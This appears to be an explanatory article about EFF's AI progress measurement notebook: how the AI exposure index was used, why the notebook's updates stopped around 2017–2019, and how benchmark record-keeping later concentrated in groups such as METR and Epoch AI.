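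Felten and colleagues meant the index to be neutral on whether AI replaces workers or helps them, so that other researchers could use it to investigate when each happens. The most common misunderstanding is that "exposed" means "about to be replaced". Judges are sixth on the list, for example, but the index does not show whether AI would take over their work or help them write judgments faster. This neutrality is defensible given the index's purpose, but it means that a high score alone is not a reason for anyone to change career.

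### Later studies

Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues used an earlier version in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2022), a study of how exposure to AI affects hiring. They also used a score for how suitable tasks are for machine learning and another exposure score by Michael Webb, because each measure makes different assumptions about what AI can do. A result that holds under all three is much less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one survey or of the data EFF collected.

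In *AI and Jobs*, a study for the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) used the 2021 index to decide which workers were most exposed to AI, then examined what had happened to their employment. They explained exposure in terms of how many of a job's tasks AI can perform, which is reasonable for such measures in general but not quite right for this index, which is based on abilities and how closely people think AI is related to them. The distinction matters for any study that finds no effect on jobs, because a measure that puts the wrong workers in the exposed group would make a real effect hard to see.

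The index is also getting old. *Felten et al. (2021)*, an entry in Empirical Economics of AI's online guide to datasets, classifies it as a one-time static snapshot and lists a 2025 paper on AI and ageing workforces among those connected with it. Researchers can update the job descriptions whenever O*NET does, but the ten applications still reflect what EFF had recorded by about 2017. Because the team published the whole table of applications and abilities, anyone interested only in language models can recalculate the scores without the games and music.

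Gulati (2025), in *Benchmarking the Future of Work*, returned to measured progress. His index links the rise in benchmark scores for language, reasoning, vision and tasks that combine them to 52 human abilities, and then to occupations. This method is much closer to the 2018 one than to the 2021 one, and it requires a current record of test results across many fields, which EFF had tried to provide.

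## Why did the project stop being updated?

An index like Gulati's needs recent test results from many fields, and EFF's notebook stopped supplying them long ago. In a notice at the top of Eckersley and Nasser's archived page, EFF writes that the project "was active during 2017 and hasn't been updated since then". EFF gives no reason there, so any explanation is an inference. The date is also wrong, because the tables below the notice include results from 2018 and 2019.

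### When the updates ended

The image tables on the archived page end in February 2018, but the language tables continue for another year. At least eleven entries come from six papers published in 2018 or 2019. The latest are for GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019, so someone was still adding to the notebook almost twenty months after the project's launch.

The late entries also raised the number of solved metrics from 62 to 66. All four additions are for reading tests. Two are the SQuAD scores, on which BERT passed the human level in October 2018. The other two are from the Children's Book Test, in which a program fills in a word missing from a passage of a children's story. GPT-2 got 93.3% of the missing common nouns right, compared with 71.9% for the best earlier entry.

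These updates look occasional rather than regular. The SQuAD tables have no entries between September 2017 and October 2018, so they omit the systems that first reached the human exact-match score in January 2018. Someone may have added three of the six papers on the same day. The GPT-2 paper compares its results with those of two others among the six, FRAGE, a method for representing rare words, and a paper on tracking characters in stories. Anyone reading the GPT-2 paper would therefore have found references to the other two.

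The pace had dropped long before updates stopped in 2019. The notebook gained 66 measurements in the few weeks before the September 2017 build and only 43 over the next seventeen months. Some of the 43 were older results that EFF had missed, such as the Transformer's translation scores from June 2017. The slowdown in autumn 2017 is therefore the main change to explain, and the final stop is a separate, smaller question.

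| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes its grant to EFF |
| 20 June 2017 | EFF launches the notebook |
| 20 September 2017 | Latest result in the September build |
| 30 November 2017 | Stanford announces the first AI Index |
| 10 February 2018 | Latest result in the archived image tables |
| 10 September 2018 | The Partnership on AI announces Eckersley's appointment |
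| 7 December 2018 | Papers with Code's importer first appears |
| 14 February 2019 | Latest result found on the archived page |
| About 2020 or 2021 | Last change to the code on GitHub |

The last row is approximate because a May 2026 copy of SourcePulse's directory dates the project's last commit only to "5 years ago". A commit is any saved change, even one corrected word, so this one isn't evidence that anybody was still collecting results. It may have been the change that added the archive notice. EFF almost certainly wrote the notice after the GPT-2 scores were added, and whoever wrote it probably relied on memory of when the project had been busy instead of checking the tables.

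### Eckersley's departure

Eckersley left EFF in 2018 to become director of research at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that several large technology companies had founded two years earlier. The Partnership announced his appointment about a year after the updates slowed, so his departure can't have caused the slowdown, but it better explains why EFF never revived the project. The BERT and GPT-2 entries are later than the announcement, but the tables don't show who added them, and Eckersley may have done so from outside EFF. He died in September 2022.

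His attention had probably shifted to other work before he left. In February 2018 he co-authored a long report on malicious uses of AI with several people who had helped with the notebook, and in August EFF published his paper on military AI. These were the kinds of policy question EFF had wanted the data for. By the end of 2017 he must have had a fair idea of which fields were advancing quickly, and a few more months of CIFAR-10 scores would not have changed it much.

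### A pilot that nobody took over

In the September build, Eckersley and Nasser called the notebook a "pilot project" that "tracks progress". The archived version more modestly describes it as collecting data "with the intent to track progress". A pilot is meant to show whether something is worth continuing, but someone then has to agree to continue it. EFF had hoped that a coalition of organisations would take it on.

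The archived page shows no sign of a coalition. It names the same four contributors and single funder as the September build, although Eckersley and Nasser had promised to keep the list of authors accurate as other people joined. Small contributions might not have earned a mention, but a partner organisation surely would have. A lack of interest does not explain why the updates stopped, since SourcePulse counts 445 GitHub users who have starred the project, which is roughly like bookmarking it.

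The two outsiders who joined after the launch help to explain why so few people kept contributing. Yann Bayle added his own music test. Dustin Schwenk worked at the Allen Institute, whose science questions and Aristo scores were added at about the same time. Both had a good reason to contribute once, because a place in the notebook drew attention to their work, but little reason to return every month to update other people's tables, such as the one for speech recognition.

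A team that set a new record also gained little from sending it to EFF, because the result was already in a paper and, for popular tests such as SQuAD, on the official leaderboard.

Starting the collection was also much easier than maintaining it. InfoQ reported that EFF went through many blog posts and websites to compile its first overview. This produced hundreds of old results at once, but somebody had to notice each new one. Benenson's vision list had probably stopped being updated before EFF began.

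If a person had spent fifteen minutes a month checking each of the 76 metrics outside Atari, the work would have taken 19 hours a month. That is dull but manageable for a paid employee, and a lot to ask of a volunteer. By this estimate, the notebook needed one person whose job included upkeep, and a large coalition would have been helpful but not essential.

The Atari tables support this. Adding a paper's results had become fairly quick, but nobody was looking for new papers. In September the notebook had a program for importing results from one particular paper. By the time EFF archived the page, Eckersley and Nasser had a more general one that could read tables pasted from several papers. But the archived tables for Alien, Amidar and Assault end in July 2017 and omit Rainbow, a paper from that October.

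Other parts of the archived page are also unfinished. Eckersley and Nasser had considered writing scrapers for two sets of pedestrian detection results, and those metrics still have no scores. The links for editing data did not yet appear beside the graphs. A note on defensive security software ends mid-sentence.

### The end of the grant

Open Philanthropy's $199,000 would have paid for one or two experienced technologists in San Francisco for about a year, including benefits and overheads. The money would have run out around the end of 2017 if EFF spent it at a steady rate from November 2016.

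That fits the slowdown much better than Eckersley's departure does. The evidence is still circumstantial, because EFF may have spent the grant more slowly or used some of it on other AI policy work. EFF also had income from its members and could have paid for 19 hours a month without a grant. But a grant for "preliminary work" gives an organisation a natural point to stop, and EFF would have needed a reason to continue.

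The updates most likely stopped because EFF had finished a pilot, the pilot's senior author had turned to the policy questions behind it, and nobody had the job of keeping the tables current. The end of the grant probably made it easier to let the updates lapse.

### Trackers that came too late

Other trackers are a weaker explanation. The first AI Index appeared close enough to the slowdown to have contributed to it, and EFF might reasonably have decided that a university could do this work better. But the Index covered far fewer tasks and used EFF's speech data, which gave EFF a reason to keep at least that table up to date. EFF didn't do this, and its archived table for the Switchboard speech benchmark still lacks Microsoft's result from August 2017.

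Papers with Code can't explain the slowdown, because it opened in the summer of 2018 and its importer for EFF's data appeared more than a year after the September build. It could have contributed to the final stop in 2019, since by then anyone with a new result had a more popular place to post it.

The field was also becoming harder to fit into EFF's format. The GPT-2 entries are labeled "zero shot", meaning that the model was tested without first training on the test's own examples. Eckersley and Nasser had wanted a metric to specify what kind of data a system learns from, and GPT-2 had learned from millions of web pages. Its perplexity on Penn Treebank, a collection of news text, was 35.76, compared with 46.54 for the best earlier entry. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a program is choosing between, so lower is better. The table shows this improvement but has no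 column for the difference in training.

The notebook also has no single entry for GPT-2, only scores in several tables. This poor fit would have been a serious obstacle for anyone who wanted to start updating it again in 2019, though it probably had little to do with why people stopped in 2017.

### The upkeep that a program might have done

Eckersley and Nasser had listed the task of keeping their notebook up to date among the unsolved problems of AI. The notebook includes the metric "Automatically find new relevant ML results on arXiv" under the problem of extracting numerical results from a scientific paper, which is a subproblem of reading and understanding one. The metric has no scores or target, and it still has a question mark on the archived page.

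A program that collects results from papers has to find the tables in each paper, work out what each number measures, separate the paper's own results from those of other papers, and match the name of the test to one already in the collection. Contributors to the notebook made mistakes at each of these steps, as with IBM's CallHome score and the two spellings of Pitfall.

Small error rates also add up. Suppose a program gets the system, the test, the score and the date right 95% of the time each, and that its mistakes are independent. The share of rows with no mistake is then:

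0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81

About 19% of the rows, or roughly 320 of the 1,745 on the archived page, would have at least one error. These errors particularly affect a graph of the best score at each date. If the program copies a number that is too low, the graph doesn't change, but a number that is too high stays on it as a false record until a real system beats it.

The developers of Papers with Code worked on the same problem and in 2020 published *AxCell*, a paper about a program that extracts results from the tables in machine learning papers. They considered the program good enough for semi-automated use, in which it suggests entries and a person checks them. This would have saved EFF a good deal of searching and typing, but someone would still have had to check the entries.

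Language models have become much better at reading papers since then, but papers often leave out a test condition or reprint a rival's score without explaining where it came from. Even a program that read perfectly would have to guess the missing details or leave the entry blank.

### What happened to Papers with Code

Papers with Code had most of what EFF lacked: full-time developers, a format that many researchers used, and coverage of thousands of tests. Researchers also had a stronger reason to add their results to it, because their colleagues looked there. At the end of 2019 the team joined Facebook's AI division, which gave the site one of the richest owners in the industry.

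Meta (formerly Facebook) closed Papers with Code in July 2025. Copies of its data survive, as does EFF's notebook, but saved copies aren't updated with new results. Staff and money clearly helped Papers with Code last far longer than the EFF project, but it still depended on Meta to keep funding it.

### Who keeps the records in 2026

Specialised research organisations now do much of this work. Epoch AI maintains databases on the computing power used to train models, as well as on AI hardware, investment and data centres. It also regularly tests new models itself, which allows it to keep test conditions consistent. EFF could not do that because it only copied scores that others had published. Running tests costs much more than copying scores, because it means paying for the models and the staff to run them. Open Philanthropy, which funded EFF's pilot, has also supported Epoch AI.

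METR, a non-profit research group, tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. Its main measure is the time horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person.

The records now depend heavily on a few such groups. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined a sample of evidence on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Excluding routine records of model releases, the sample included 71 measurements, of which 52 came from METR and only six from peer-reviewed publications.

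Costa summarised the concentration with the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market:

H = Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is the share of the measurements that comes from source i. If all of them came from one source, H would be 1. METR's share is 52/71, or 0.73, which contributes 0.536 to the total of 0.542. Dividing 1 by 0.542 gives 1.85, so although sixteen sources appear in the sample, it is slightly more concentrated than if two sources had each supplied half.

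The figure somewhat exaggerates the problem. Costa chose the sample for a study of computing power and time horizons, so METR's results were especially likely to appear in it. Costa describes it as an audit sample, not a census. Other groups publish many test results that such a study would not need.

The sample also has large gaps. Of the 62 systems, 43 have an estimate of training compute and 26 have a METR time horizon, but only seven have both. Companies that keep their models private often don't disclose their training compute. All 35 publicly downloadable models have a compute estimate, but none has a METR time horizon.

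When most of the evidence comes from one group, a change in its test affects nearly everyone's record. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both an older and a newer version of its tasks. On average, when the time horizon doubled on the old version, it rose by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. Because the comparison covers only seven systems, the uncertainty is wide, from just over 2 to about 2.6. Costa estimated that reliably detecting a 10% difference in scale would take about 31 systems.

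Costa does not blame METR for this, and credits its careful documentation with making the audit possible. He worries about the lack of other groups measuring the same systems over the same years. Their measurements would show how much of a trend comes from METR's choice of tasks.
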